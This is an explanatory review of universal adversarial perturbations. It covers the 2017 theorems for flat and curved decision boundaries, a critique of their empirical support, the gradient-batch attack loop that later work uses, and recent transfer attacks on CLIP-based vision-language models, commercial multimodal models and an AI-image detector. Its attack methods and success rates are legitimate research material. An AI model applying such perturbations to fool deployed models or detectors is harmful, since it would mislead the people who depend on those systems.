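*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) proves one theorem for flat decision boundaries and another for curved ones. Both theorems assume that every image is the same distance from the boundary, and use that distance as the unit of length to keep the formulas simple.

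The flat theorem assumes that the boundary near each image is flat, at least out to a distance ρ. It also assumes that the normals lie close to a subspace S of m dimensions, so that projecting any unit normal onto S leaves a length of at least s. Then there is a vector v of length at most

ρ = √(e × m) ÷ (δ × s)

such that adding either v or −v changes the decision on at least a share 1 − δ of images. Here e is 2.718.

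The proof uses a random v from S. The component of v along a typical normal has size about ρ ÷ √m, and v or −v crosses the boundary if that size is at least 1. If ρ is as large as the formula requires, the probability of failing on any given image is at most δ. The average fooling rate over all choices of v is therefore at least 1 − δ, so at least one v reaches that rate.

For a linear classifier with ten classes, the normals to the decision boundaries span at most nine dimensions. If the perturbation may fail on 20% of images, the formula gives a length of 25 times the distance to the boundary for m = 9 dimensions. At the same failure rate, the length rises to 82 times that distance for m = 100.

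In deep networks, the normals to the decision boundary span more dimensions than there are classes, so the perturbation that the theorem guarantees is too large to explain the small ones that the algorithm finds. The theorem also lets the attacker choose between v and −v for each image, but a universal perturbation must be the same for every image. In a linear classifier with two equally common classes, adding v moves one class towards the boundary and the other away from it, so a single v can fool the classifier on only about half of the images.

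That limit matters less when there are many classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, pushing every image towards the same class could change the decision on 99.9% of images, even if the boundaries are flat. The dominant labels suggest that real universal perturbations do something similar.

The gap between 38% and 85% is also weaker evidence against the flat model than it may seem, because the algorithm chooses its direction to fool the network on as many images as possible, while the comparison vector is random. The 2016 paper had already given this explanation for the gap when Moosavi Dezfooli, in his 2019 thesis, took it as a sign that the model fails. A fairer test compares random vectors from two different subspaces, as the 2017 paper does.

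### What curvature adds

As the previous section showed, if a boundary bends around an input like a circle of radius R, moving the input sideways by s brings it about s² ÷ 2R closer to the boundary. The input therefore crosses the boundary after moving about √(2R). Both v and −v work, so the attacker doesn't need to choose the sign for each image.

The curved theorem assumes that a subspace S of m dimensions contains such directions for almost all images. For each image, it considers the plane containing the boundary normal and a random direction from S. With a probability of at least 1 − β, the region of the original class in that plane must lie inside a circle of radius R that touches the boundary at its nearest point. This has to hold out to a distance ρ from the image, where:

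ρ = 2R × √(2 ln(2/δ) ÷ m) + √(2R)

There is then a single vector v of length at most ρ that changes the decision on at least a fraction 1 − δ − β of images. The theorem holds whether or not the normals point in similar directions.

The two theorems imply that universal perturbations become easier to find as more curved directions are shared, but harder to find as the normals spread over more dimensions. With R = 50 and δ = 0.1, raising m from 100 to 500 reduces the length given by the curved formula from 34 to 21. The length given by the flat formula rises from 165 to 369, even if the normals lie entirely in S.

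The original paper states the theorem for curved boundaries in terms of a curvature κ and gives the circle's radius as 1/κ. Its inequalities imply a radius of 1/(2κ), which the formula here uses. The printed condition for the curved boundary also has its inequality reversed, although the proof uses the correct one.

To test the theory, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 100 CIFAR-10 training images to find shared curved directions, as in the previous section. For 1,000 unseen images, a LeNet's decision boundary bent around the image, on average, along random mixtures of these directions. This supports the theorem's assumption but doesn't prove it, because the team measured curvature only at the nearest boundary point, and the theorem requires the bend to continue out to ρ.

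The fooling rates are stronger evidence. Random vectors from the curved subspace changed the decision on nearly 85% of unseen images, at a fifth of the size that random noise would need. The DeepFool-based algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 training images, did about as well. Random vectors from the subspace of shared normals fooled the classifier on 65% of images at best, so curvature explains some of the fooling that the normals alone do not.

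On ImageNet, the matrix of second derivatives was too large for Moosavi Dezfooli to compute a whole curved subspace, so he used only the most curved shared direction, estimated from 200 images. It fooled CaffeNet on 67.2% of images. He compares this with the 38% fooling rate from the normals, but that figure comes from a random mixture of 100 directions. The single leading direction of the normals would have been a fairer comparison.

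The theory also suggests that retraining on a few universal perturbations does not fully protect a network because other curved directions remain available to the attacker. Some of these directions are common to different networks, which may be why perturbations computed for one network also fool others. The leading directions for LeNet and Network in Network nearly coincided, and a direction computed on CaffeNet was also curved for VGG-16 in most of the examples shown.

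### What replaced the DeepFool loop

Later attacks mostly dropped DeepFool. *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Benz, 2020) lists several alternatives. One uses the Jacobians of a network's hidden layers, and another trains a generative network to produce the perturbation. Fast Feature Fool needs no training images because it looks for a perturbation that strongly changes the network's internal features. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, the original DeepFool-based algorithm needed at least about 10,000 images to beat a later data-free attack.

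The usual approach when images are available is now gradient training on small batches. *CIVA* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that act on what they see, gives a short version of the loop:

1. Add the current v to a batch of images.
2. Compute the average gradient, with respect to v, of a loss that measures how far the model's output has changed.
3. Move every entry of v by a small fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign.
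4. Clip v to the allowed L-infinity size and continue with the next batch.

The images in a batch can be processed in parallel, and averaging over them prevents any one image from determining the whole step. The loss doesn't need to involve classes, so the same loop also works on models that have no decision boundary for DeepFool to find.

*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) treats this loop as the baseline and names SGA, an attack built on it, as the state of the art. The study's test conditions are close to those of 2016, with 10,000 ImageNet images, a perturbation limit of 10/255 and older networks such as VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. With 20 passes and batches of 125, the attack takes 1,600 updates.

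Even with better attacks, perturbations still carry over poorly to some networks. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) reports that an existing data-free attack computed on AlexNet, a network much like CaffeNet, had a fooling rate of 96.7% on AlexNet itself. Its rate was 72.3% on VGG-16 but only 43.6% on ResNet-152, below the 48.0% that the CaffeNet perturbation achieved there in 2016.

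### Vision-language models

Much of the recent work attacks models that combine images and text. Many of these models process images with a version of CLIP, which turns images and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, with matching pairs close together. An attacker can compute a perturbation on public CLIP models and use it against a model whose weights are secret.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, do this with up to 64 CLIP models. Their untargeted attack uses the batch loop to push each image's embedding away from its original position, and their targeted attack pulls it towards a caption the attacker chooses. Computing gradients for all 64 models at every step would take too long, so each step uses 16, favouring those that the current perturbation fools least and those the attack has rarely used. With a limit of 12/255, the perturbations worked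 across datasets, models and tasks, including image captioning and answering questions about images. They worked better when the attack had more CLIP models to choose from.

An attacker can also fool ordinary classifiers using only a single CLIP model. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports success rates of 84% to 90% on three classifiers for Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. The study's released perturbations have limits of 16/255 and 32/255, up to about three times the 2016 limit, so they may be much easier to see.

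In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial models with a single perturbation meant to make any image look like a chosen target. They report success rates on unseen images that were 23.7% higher on GPT-4o and 19.9% higher on Gemini 2.0 than those of the best earlier universal attack. Both models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

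Other studies extend the idea to several inputs at once. *LAMP* (2026) attacks models that compare multiple images, and succeeded 70.2% of the time against one defence, versus 56.3% for a 2025 attack. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines a universal image perturbation with a universal text change that replaces a word in each caption with the same substitute.

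A universal perturbation is usually weaker than one made for a particular image, especially when the attacker can change only part of the picture. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) tested this on a detector of AI-generated images, confining the changes to a band of each image. A single universal perturbation made the detector accept about 35% of the fakes as real, fewer than perturbations computed separately for each image did.
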